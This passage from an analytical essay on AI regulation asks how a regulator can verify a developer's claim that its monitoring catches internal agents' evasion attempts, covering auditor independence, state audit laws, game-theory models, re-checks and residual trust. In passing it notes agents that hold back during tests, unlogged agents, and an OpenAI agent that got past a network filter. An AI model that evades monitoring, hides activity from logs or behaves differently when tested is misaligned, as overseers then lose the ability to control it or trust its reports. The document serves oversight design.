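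The checks on Boeing's 737 MAX failed differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees certify much of the aircraft on its behalf. Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and later made it more powerful without properly informing key FAA officials. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they perceived undue pressure.

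The FAA had relied on people whose careers depended on the company they were checking, and it no longer knew enough to notice what they left out. The internal teams that AI companies promised in September's White House accord will be in a similar position. They may do excellent work, but a regulator shouldn't count them as an independent check.

### Who evaluates AI companies in 2026

Unlike Andersen, AI evaluators mostly don't take fees from the companies they check, but they still depend on them. METR is funded by donations, and AI companies give it model access and free computing. NPR reports that it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees, but METR has disclosed that these arrangements encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies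 give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

This dependence can limit testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four, although the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Axios found that evaluators often share a single capped connection to a model, so they can't run large tests before release. Good tests can also be expensive. One firm that wanted to build a harder hacking test would have had to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

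The companies also choose who examines them. OpenAI coordinated the outside assessments of GPT-5, including those of the model's ability to deceive people and subvert oversight. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would embed evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. This is closer to what Dario Amodei promised than METR's separate reviews are. But Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and according to NPR, the companies didn't mention the possible conflict in their press releases. Nothing suggests that Accenture's evaluators have softened a finding, but a firm that audits a company while earning money from its success has the same kind of conflict as Andersen had.

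In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) classify an outside assessor as a third party if it has no contractual relationship with the company it examines, and as a second party if it does. By this definition, the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November are second parties, although the industry usually calls such work third-party evaluation.

The field is also small. A single organization, METR, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Its reviews have been among the most critical that outsiders have published, so its wide reach is partly a sign of quality. But if METR's methods miss some kind of risk, five companies and two public bodies could miss it too.

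People also move between AI companies and the organizations that check them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak at AISI, and both later joined OpenAI, which fired them this autumn. Such moves can make evaluators gentler with a possible future employer. They can also bring people into the companies who take outside scrutiny seriously, as Korbak's and Balesni's dealings with safety groups suggest. Shares are a more straightforward problem because, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, assessors who come from AI companies may own equity that they can't sell for some time.

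### Comparing the remedies

An evaluator that refuses payment from the company it evaluates does not risk losing a fee. But it then needs donors, whose support Koivula and Tlaie call unpredictable and insufficient, and it still has to ask the company for access. Refusing payment is therefore a partial remedy, and it is hard to extend to an industry that needs hundreds of auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie would have the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. That would cover even the most thorough audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimated at several million dollars a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to start it. A company that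 disliked a finding could no longer cut off the assessor's fee, but in a voluntary scheme it could stop contributing or refuse the assessor access.

Who chooses the auditor may matter as much as who pays it. Suppose a developer can hire three equally good auditors one after another and show the regulator the first pass it gets. Each auditor passes 20% of false claims, so a false claim has about a 49% chance of passing at least once. Nearly all true claims pass too. About 60 true claims and six false ones then reach the regulator, so the probability that a claim is true is 0.91, instead of 0.96 with a single audit, even though every auditor is honest. Assigning auditors at random prevents this, as does requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin.

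Random assignment works best with many competent auditors. With only four or five, several may have conflicts of interest with a particular developer, and the developer can often guess which auditor it will get. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for listed companies' auditors, but a small field soon runs out of replacements.

Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce auditors' incentive to please a company that might later hire them. American law, for example, makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top financial post at the company they audited. A similar rule for AI evaluators would be easy to write but might discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators, because most of the jobs that use their skills are at AI companies. Shapiro noticed this problem in other fields, where restricting moves between overseers and the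 industries they oversee kept out experience along with conflicts of interest. Banning evaluators from holding shares in the companies they evaluate would deter fewer skilled people.

Professional standards and licences help most with incompetence. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists, who broadly agreed that AI assurance needs technical, legal and risk management skills but disagreed about who should certify practitioners. Their report concludes that certification is "not a silver bullet". Licensing also lets a regulator punish auditors by revoking their licences, but even well-qualified auditors have a reason to please whoever hires them. Gujarat's auditors already needed certification from the state's pollution board and misreported anyway.

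If a regulator could adopt only one package, the Gujarat combination of random assignment, central payment and re-checks would be the natural choice, because researchers have tested it against the usual arrangement. Cooling-off rules and licences could then address problems it does not solve.

### What Illinois and California require

Illinois became the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

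Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

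The developer still picks and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. A ban on financial interests stops the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the audit fee gives it a similar reason to be lenient. Power's criticism also applies to compliance audits, because much of what the auditor checks is a framework that the developer wrote. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that this framework must cover risks from the internal use of frontier models. If the hypothetical developer put its 99% figure in the framework and promised to test it every quarter, an auditor could check whether the tests took place and what they found. If the framework promised only to "maintain appropriate monitoring", the developer could comply even if the actual rate were 95%.

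California's SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of AI auditors, called "independent verification organizations", according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency designates organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying suitable measures and methods. It must also convene working groups on standards and criteria, and report their findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation.

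SB 813 doesn't require developers to use these organisations. Its author's press release, on the California Senate website, describes a voluntary framework. A developer with something to hide can therefore decline to take part, though its absence might be noticed if its rivals join.

AB 1405, the companion bill on registering AI auditors, became law on the same day, 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A March draft would have banned conflicts of interest and had the state handle reports of misconduct, according to a summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. A 2025 draft, as described by California Assembly staff, defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute required an independent auditor to carry out. By that definition, a voluntary assessment under SB 813 wouldn't have counted.

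Illinois will require audits but let developers choose their auditors, while California will have officially approved assessors that developers don't have to use. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring an audit and choosing the auditor itself from an approved list, but neither Illinois nor California has done so.

### Why a regulator might be lax

Regulatory officials may be lax because they want jobs in the industry or an easier life, and it can be hard to tell them from diligent officials until something goes wrong. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) studies this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies of others who are doing better.

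In each round of their game, a user decides whether to trust and adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to pay extra to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to write and enforce rules. Enforcement costs the regulator c, plus v whenever it punishes an unsafe developer. If the user adopts the system, the regulator receives the same funding whether or not it enforced the rules.

Let x be the share of users who trust and y the share of developers who build safely. Being diligent then changes a regulator's payoff by −c − x(1 − y)v, which is always negative, so more and more regulators become lax. Developers then have no reason to build safely, and heavier fines don't help because lax regulators don't impose them. If unsafe AI leaves users worse off than having no AI, they stop trusting it. If it still benefits them a little, they keep using it even though developers build unsafely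 and regulators are lax.

The government could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but this incentive weakens as developers become safer. In the paper's simulations, diligence costs 0.5 and the reward for a catch, minus the cost of punishing, is 1.5. If all users trust, diligence is therefore worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As developers improve, regulators become less diligent, and unsafe developers return. In some simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

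The best remedy is to let users see each regulator's record and refuse AI overseen by a lax one. A lax regulator then loses its funding. Alalawi and colleagues find that this can produce safe development and justified trust if regulation isn't too expensive. In one of their examples, the funding is worth 4 and diligence costs 0.5, so when everyone trusts, a diligent regulator ends up 3.5 better off than a lax one, even if every developer is already safe.

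The funding assumption suits a private certifier better than a public agency, whose budget doesn't normally fall when people stop using chatbots. A legislature could take the users' place by tying an agency's budget or its leaders' posts to evidence of diligence. The legislature would need to see that evidence, and an institute that keeps its evaluations secret, as CAISSI now does, gives outsiders little of it. The model also takes the regulators' reputations as given, but somebody has to find out which regulators are diligent, and that person needs checking too.

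A later model suggests that whoever checks the auditors and regulators needn't do so constantly. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often. One strategy in its game is to check every round until the developer has behaved well for a set number of rounds, then check occasionally at random, returning to constant checking after a bad result. In the model, AI becomes safe and widely used when penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and checking costs little enough for users to keep doing it at least occasionally. The players are users and developers, but a regulator could check its auditors in the same way.

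### Whether the regress is fatal

A check can be worth something without an infinite series of further checks behind it, and the upper layers can be much smaller than the lower ones. Suppose an audit firm gains €1 million in repeat business by going easy on a developer, but would lose €20 million in future earnings if anyone proved that it had. Going easy then loses money on average if re-checks expose more than one in 20 such reports. If a re-check always exposes a false report, the regulator needs to repeat only a little over 5% of audits. A third layer that repeated 5% of the re-checks would add only 0.25% to the cost of the original audits.

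With so few frontier developers, however, a re-check rate of 5% is too low. If six developers each had one audit a year, only one audit among them would be re-checked about every three years, and by then the models would have changed several times. A regulator would do better to repeat part of every audit, such as 50 of the 1,000 staged attempts, chosen after the auditor has reported. The regulator might also hesitate to take away the licence of one of the few audit firms that can do the work, and the firms will know that.

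Re-checks discourage dishonesty, but they don't necessarily correct honest mistakes. In the running example, an average of 54 true claims and 2.4 false ones pass the first audit. A second auditor of equal quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, passes 90% of those true claims and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 48.6 true claims and 0.48 false ones, and the probability that a passed claim is true rises from 0.96 to 0.99.

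If the second auditor uses the same tests and makes the same errors, it passes all the claims that the first one passed, so the probability stays at 0.96 and the regulator has paid twice for the same information. Most real cases will lie in between. For example, if the second auditor passes 60% of the false claims that fooled the first, the probability is 0.97.

Adding auditors also delays more honest developers. Of the 60 whose monitoring works as described, six fail the first audit and, if the errors are independent, another 5.4 fail the second, so nearly one in five is wrongly held up. Shapiro saw the same dilemma in rules for agents generally, which can be strict enough to block good conduct or loose enough to allow bad conduct.

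Each auditor or regulator needs to be checked by someone else, and this regress is harmless only if the checks fail independently. Two audit firms may fail together if they hire from the same small group of researchers, use the same benchmark and depend on the same company for access. An auditor and a whistleblower are more independent, because an engineer who knows that the monitoring was off doesn't rely on the auditor's method. A court that can compel documents offers another kind of check, though a slow one.

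A regulator can also test its auditors with cases whose answer it already knows. It could ask a developer to weaken a copy of the developer's monitoring system until the copy flagged only 95% of a fixed set of attempts, then see whether an auditor who hadn't been told would pass it. If an auditor passed four of 20 such systems, the regulator would have its first real evidence for the 20% error rate assumed here, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Anyone could check the score against the known answers, including a citizen who trusted neither the auditor nor the regulator. But the developer would have to build the weakened systems honestly, and the test would only measure how well auditors catch faults someone had thought to plant.

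## What must still be taken on trust from the developer

Every check on the monitoring claim has needed something from the developer. A court needs its documents, a safety case needs its facts, and an auditor needs its logs. That suggests an argument that a regulator must trust the developer in the end, whatever institutions surround it:

1. Every check on a safety claim uses evidence.
2. Only the developer can supply some of that evidence.
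3. The regulator therefore depends on the developer.
4. The regulator therefore has to trust the developer.

### From dependence to trust

It is hard to dispute that checking a safety claim requires evidence. Without evidence, a regulator can still limit the damage if the claim is false, for example by keeping AI agents off every network that leads to a hospital, but this doesn't test the claim.

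The law partly determines how much evidence only the developer can supply. Some evidence is already available from other sources. Cloud providers have billing records, Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, and engineers can talk to the attorney general. If a regulator required the developer to copy its logs to an outside archive every night, the developer would no longer be their only source. But no law could give outsiders a record of a test that someone at the company thought of and quietly decided not to run.

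So even if the regulator refuses permission, it depends on the developer, because it then counts on the developer to switch the agents off.

The argument wrongly infers trust from dependence. The bus passenger depended on her driver completely without needing to trust him. Similarly, a regulator with no opinion of the executives may still believe the developer's list of running agents, because omitting 20 agents would risk a €1.5 billion fine and the cloud provider's bills would probably expose the omission. A false list would also have to match the electricity use and the record of alerts, and each additional record makes a lie harder to keep consistent.

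A regulator needs to trust the developer only where incentives and cross-checks both fail, which happens when the chance of detecting a false claim is close to zero and there is no second source to check it against. Residual trust is what the regulator must still take on the developer's word after all the checks. The regulator can avoid even this by refusing permission, or by letting the AI agents run as a gamble, without any view of the developer's honesty. But if it wants a good reason to believe the claim, that reason will have to involve the developer's character.

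Outsiders must still rely on trust mainly for how complete an AI developer's disclosures are, how hard it looks for danger, how it behaves between inspections, and how well it judges risks that nobody can yet test.

### What nobody has mentioned

An auditor can verify every item on a developer's list and still not know about a model, an incident or a failed test that the developer hasn't disclosed.

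Incidents are particularly likely to go unreported. Avin and colleagues point out that a developer risks its reputation when it shares its own incidents, especially if it can't trust competitors to share theirs. They suggest that, until the law requires reporting, companies could report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. These reports would show regulators what tends to go wrong in the industry, but they would do little to test the monitoring claim, because regulators couldn't tell whose monitoring had failed.

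Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many attempts both missed. In the invented safety case, the developer's staff found 40 real attempts in the logs. Suppose an outside team searches the same logs without seeing the staff's list and finds 30, including 20 on the list. The outsiders found half of the staff's 40, so they probably found about half of all the attempts, which suggests a total of about 60. The two searches found 50 different attempts between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way.

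The outside team would need weeks with sensitive logs, which costs money and creates a security risk. The estimate is also too low if some attempts are so subtle that both teams tend to overlook them. Neither team could find an attempt by an agent whose activity was never logged.

A regulator could make the developer register every test before running it, so that others could see when a result had not been reported. Registration takes little effort, although it would annoy engineers who run dozens of quick experiments a day. The developer could still run a test informally and register it only once it expected to pass.

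Counting the developer's machines and protecting whistleblowers would further reduce what the regulator has to take on trust. The regulator would still have to take the developer's word that there is no small project on the company's own hardware, known only to a few people who all have reasons to keep quiet.

### How hard the developer looked

A developer can truthfully say "We looked for serious problems and found none" whether it searched hard for a year or only for an afternoon. A ban on false statements therefore gives the developer little reason to search harder, unless the developer also describes the search.

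How thoroughly the developer searched matters a great deal to the regulator. Suppose the regulator again starts with a 0.6 probability that the monitoring claim is true. If the claim is false, a thorough search has an 80% chance of revealing the problem and a cursory one has a 20% chance. When an honest developer reports that it found nothing, the probability rises to 0.88 after a thorough search but only to 0.65 after a cursory one. If the regulator thinks the two kinds of search are equally likely, the probability rises to 0.75.

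A regulator can ask for staff hours and computing bills, but an unmotivated team can spend many hours on easy tests. Paying for results works better, and Avin and colleagues recommend bounties for outsiders who find safety flaws or bias in released AI systems, like those software companies already pay for security bugs. Twitter offered one in 2021 for finding biases in its image cropping.

The developer could offer €100,000 for any new method that gets an agent past the monitoring more than half the time. A single miss would not disprove the claim, which allows for a 1% miss rate. A skilled team that expects to spend €20,000 will find the attempt worthwhile if it thinks its chance of success is above one in five. If several such teams have access and none tries, they presumably think their chances are worse than that. The regulator then learns something about the monitoring without having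 to judge how hard the developer's own staff tried to defeat it.

The public can't attack a company's internal agents, so the developer would have to invite vetted teams to do it, and would set the rules on what they may attack. The developer knows best where the monitoring is weakest, and it could exclude that part on grounds of confidentiality.

Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI will look at effort more directly. Transluce's staff will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. They can also run some of their own tests on the models, and will have many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. If their tests find deception that OpenAI's missed, that will be good evidence that OpenAI could have looked harder. But they will see only selected tests, and there may be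 nothing to review for tests that OpenAI considered and dropped.

Even with these safeguards, the regulator still relies on the conscience of individual engineers. An engineer who notices an odd pattern in the logs at the end of the day can stay to investigate it or go home, and if she ignores it, nobody else will know about it.

### What happens between inspections

Monitoring that works on the day of an inspection may be off on other days. Suppose a developer switches it off for one group of agents for ten days to finish an urgent job. An inspector who comes unannounced on 12 random days a year has about a 29% chance of arriving during the lapse. With 50 visits, the chance is about 77%, but inspectors would then be on site almost every week, and they would still have to notice that the monitoring was off.

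Continuous records are cheaper than constant visits. Every night the developer could send the regulator a hash, or digital fingerprint, of that day's log. The hash reveals no trade secrets and costs almost nothing. If an inspector opens the log months later and its hash no longer matches, somebody has changed it. However, a hash can't show that the log was complete when the developer created it, so the ten-day lapse might look like a period when nothing happened.

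The company's internal structure can also make lapses harder. Braithwaite (1997) argued that the separation of powers should extend from government to private businesses. In an AI company, the team that needs the agents to finish a job could lack the power to switch off the agents' monitoring. It would have to ask a second team, which has its own budget and whose bonuses don't depend on the release. A secret lapse would then require both teams to cooperate, though the arrangement would also cause some delay when an engineer has a legitimate reason to turn something off at night.

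Both teams still answer to the same chief executive, who may be most tempted to overrule the second team when a rival is about to release a better model. Safeguards can also fail without being switched off. If the people who read the alerts routinely dismiss them, the monitoring still flags 99% of attempts and the log looks perfect. The developer's claim would be true, but the monitoring would offer much less protection than the regulator supposed.

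### Risks that nobody can test

The regulator may also want to know whether next year's agents will evade the monitoring in a way nobody has yet imagined. Staged attempts cannot show this, so the developer can only offer its judgement, such as Anthropic's view that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

Most of the doubt about a developer's safety claims is about whether its opinion is correct. An honest developer could be wrong, and a regulator that trusted it completely would be wrong too. Trust matters for the narrower question of whether the company is reporting its real opinion. If its safety staff privately put the risk at 5% and the company officially describes it as negligible, a court would struggle to prove that anyone had lied, because "negligible" is a judgement.

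An outside body could ask ten staff members separately, in confidence, for their own estimates and publish only the range. If the range were far above the official figure, the company would have to explain why. This takes little effort, but staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may not trust the promise of confidentiality, and the company might start to favour optimists when hiring.

The regulator could also ask the developer to predict results that will soon be known. If the developer keeps predicting that the monitoring will miss ten of 1,000 staged attempts and it keeps missing 50, officials should discount the developer's other estimates too. Accurate predictions would be less informative, because skill at forecasting routine tests may not extend to forecasting a disaster that has never happened.

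Outside experts can challenge the developer's reasoning, and a panel is less likely to drift towards the developer's estimate if it writes down its own first. But the experts may know no more than the developer, and they have seen less of the model. The regulator still has to rely on the developer's staff to mention worries they can't yet support with evidence.

### Whether institutions replace trust, move it or help to place it

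The most confident case for institutions, made by Knowles and Richards in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), starts from the position of ordinary citizens. They argue that the public rarely decides whether to adopt a particular AI system, although most research on trust in AI imagines a user making that decision. People are instead "subject to AI" because it is part of the services and decisions they live with, often without their knowing. They therefore can't refuse it, and they have neither the time nor the expertise to assess each system.

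On this view, the public can trust or distrust only the whole arrangement of rules, auditors and enforcement around AI. Knowles and Richards take from Giddens the idea that this trust depends on whether people can see an institution working. If it never punishes anyone for breaking its rules, people stop taking the rules seriously. People also trust an institution more if other parts of the system can check its powerful members than if everyone has to rely on those members' goodwill.

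The practical proposal is for developers to write standardised documentation for expert auditors, who would have the authority to act on it. Over time, published decisions about particular systems would form something like case law. After a ruling that 95% was too low for agents with access to hospital networks, for example, the next developer would know what to expect. Knowles and Richards even think that explaining a model's workings to the public could erode trust, because it implies that people should judge the model for themselves.

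This is convincing about citizens. Someone who takes a prescribed medicine doesn't need a view on the honesty of the manufacturer's chemists if a competent authority has checked their work. But it makes the regulator's problem more pressing, since the authority now has to check that work without trusting the chemists either. The developer writes the documentation, so an undisclosed model or a half-hearted search will appear in it only if the developer reports it. The paper's list of things auditors would look for includes guarantees that the documented facts are authentic. For the four gaps, those guarantees are the hardest item on the list to get.

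Political theorists offer a more general method, institutionalised distrust, which means designing every role on the assumption that whoever fills it may be incompetent or self-interested. Democracies limit terms of office, let courts overrule ministers and use several jurors instead of one. In AI regulation, the same approach would mean rotating auditors, requiring two people to approve any change to the monitoring, and demanding test results showing that the staff who read the alerts catch problems.

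These safeguards involve trade-offs. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture, but each new auditor has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. The safeguards also work only on conduct that somebody can observe, so requiring two signatures on every change to the monitoring won't make an engineer curious about a strange log entry.

Sceptics reply that assurance only moves trust elsewhere, because a regulator that stops trusting the developer has to trust the auditor, and then whoever checks the auditor. Avin and colleagues support audits but accept that audits add to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences.

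That is true, but moving trust to another party can still be a gain if that party is unlikely to fail in the same way as the developer. The cloud provider, for example, gains nothing from hiding the developer's agents, so its bills are a useful check on the developer's list of them. If the provider were also a large investor in the developer, the sceptics would be right that moving trust achieves nothing.

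Their other objection, that assurance hides the need for trust, is harder to answer. An official who reads "independently audited" may not know that the audit began with a list of models supplied by the company. There can also be commercial reasons for encouraging confidence. *The problem with trust* (Krüger and Wilson, 2022) found that publications on AI in public and private services increasingly treat trust as a commodity, because the services need users' trust to collect data at scale. A certificate can also be used to gain that trust and get people to stop asking questions.

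Auditors should state in every audit which facts they took from the developer without checking. Some assessors already acknowledge the limits of their work. Transluce, for example, says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency, accountability and oversight. A similar statement attached to each finding would be more useful to an official with little time.

A third group thinks that trust and assurance support each other. The philosopher O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, says that more trust is not a sensible aim, because the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and not the rest. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work from Britain's national assessment of university research, says that to do this they need some sense of others' competence, honesty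 and reliability "in the relevant matters". A regulator might therefore trust a developer's account of past incidents while giving little weight to its promises about pausing.

It is harder for a regulator to judge honesty about matters it can't check, but one way is to conceal which matters those are. Suppose the developer makes several hundred factual statements in a year, and the regulator picks 50 at random and finds all of them true. The regulator can then be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the statements were false. If the developer couldn't tell which statements the regulator was able to verify, its record on the verified ones is also some evidence about the others. Otherwise, it may have been careful only about the statements it knew could be checked. A regulator that has obtained the cloud provider's bills should therefore not disclose that it has them.

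The method works for facts about logs and incidents that someone could in principle check, but not for an engineer's hunch, because she knows that no official can verify what she was thinking.

Braithwaite (1998) argues that societies should build distrust deeply into their institutions so that trust can flourish in day-to-day dealings. Trust is valuable, he says, but the more of it there is, the more likely somebody is to breach it. If the law requires every developer to undergo random tests and archive its logs with an outside party, an official can take an engineer's worry at face value in an informal conversation, because much less depends on whether the engineer is honest. She also doesn't need to treat him as a suspect to do her job.

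This fits the laboratory evidence on control reasonably well, since people there resented restrictions that their own partner had chosen to impose. Nobody has tested it on AI companies. It also sensibly relies mainly on institutions to establish facts that leave records, and on goodwill to bring out hunches and doubts that people must volunteer. The regulator should still not let a major decision rest on goodwill alone, because staff who were afraid to speak would also volunteer no worries.

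### When much rests on trust and the harm could be severe

Suppose a regulator has used every check it can and still isn't sure whether the log includes all the agents. It estimates the chance of a serious failure over the next year at 1% if the developer has been candid and 10% if it hasn't. Letting the agents run with internet access would bring €200 million in benefits, and a serious failure would cost €10 billion. Permission is worthwhile on average only if the chance of failure is below 2% (€200 million divided by €10 billion). The decision therefore depends on whether the developer has been candid, which the regulator can't check.

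Narrowing the permission can remove that dependence. Without internet access, the agents might bring €150 million in benefits, while a failure might cost €500 million. Permission is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 30%, so the regulator can grant it whether or not the developer has been candid. When officials can't agree on whether a company is honest, they should usually try to make the decision depend less on its honesty.

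The restriction has to hold. One of OpenAI's agents got past a network filter in September, so a regulator would want someone to try to get past the restriction before relying on it. But an outsider can test this directly, which is easier than finding out whether a list is complete.

It makes sense for a regulator to demand wider access when access could settle the question. An outside team that can search the logs, or an archive that keeps copies of them, could help show whether the developer's disclosures are complete and how it behaves between inspections. The regulator should not allow the dangerous use while it waits for access, or the developer will have little reason to hurry. Wider access helps much less with a risk that nobody knows how to test for, and a regulator that keeps asking for documents then may only be postponing a decision.

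If access can't settle the matter and no restriction makes the worst outcome tolerable, the regulator should refuse. Refusal will sometimes hold back a safe system and its benefits, and an honest developer will feel unfairly treated. But the people who would suffer from a failure never agreed to take that risk on the strength of the developer's character. The calculation above is also less useful here, since nobody can put a credible price on a catastrophe. A regulator with no legal power to refuse can still say publicly that it could not verify the claim.

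Accepting the risk openly is defensible when the harm would be recoverable, or when refusing would endanger people, for instance because the agents are repairing security flaws in hospital software. To accept it openly, the regulator publishes which statements it is taking on the developer's word, why it thinks they are probably true, who would be hurt if they were false, and when the permission expires. The developer should sign those statements so that it can be penalized if any are later found to be false.

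Such a notice would be politically uncomfortable and might lower public confidence. Knowles and Richards want the institutions around AI to show that it is under control, and admitting that one part isn't fully checked does the opposite in the short term. But they also want institutions to say so publicly when they find and withdraw a harmful system. A regulator could do that without seeming to have misled anyone if it had already said what it was relying on.

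### What supports each part of the monitoring claim

The table applies to a regulator that uses all the mechanisms described so far and has good access and enforceable penalties. Most regulators in 2026 would have to rely considerably more on the developer's character.

| Element of the claim | What it rests on | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an attempt, and where an agent's scope ends | Outside check: the auditor sets the definitions | Borderline cases that the definitions don't cover |
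| The monitoring flagged 990 of 1,000 staged attempts | Outside check: the auditor reruns the test or an enclave signs the result | Very little trust in the developer; some in the auditor or chip maker |
| The staged attempts resemble real ones | Evidence from the logs; outside check by testers with their own methods | Attempts nobody has thought of, and agents that hold back during tests |
| The log covers all internal agents | Outside check against cloud and electricity bills; incentive from penalties and whistleblowers | Small projects on the company's own machines |
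| The developer has reported every test run | Evidence from a register of tests; incentive from penalties | Informal trials that never entered the register |
| Staff searched hard for missed attempts | Character, mostly; incentive from bounties; outside check by a second search | Leads that an engineer noticed and didn't follow |
| The monitoring stays on and unchanged between visits | Evidence from nightly hashes; outside check by unannounced visits; incentive from penalties | Gaps in the log that look like quiet days |
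| The rate will hold for more capable agents | Character, for candour about doubts; outside check by experts on the reasoning | The staff's unreported worries, and a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure |
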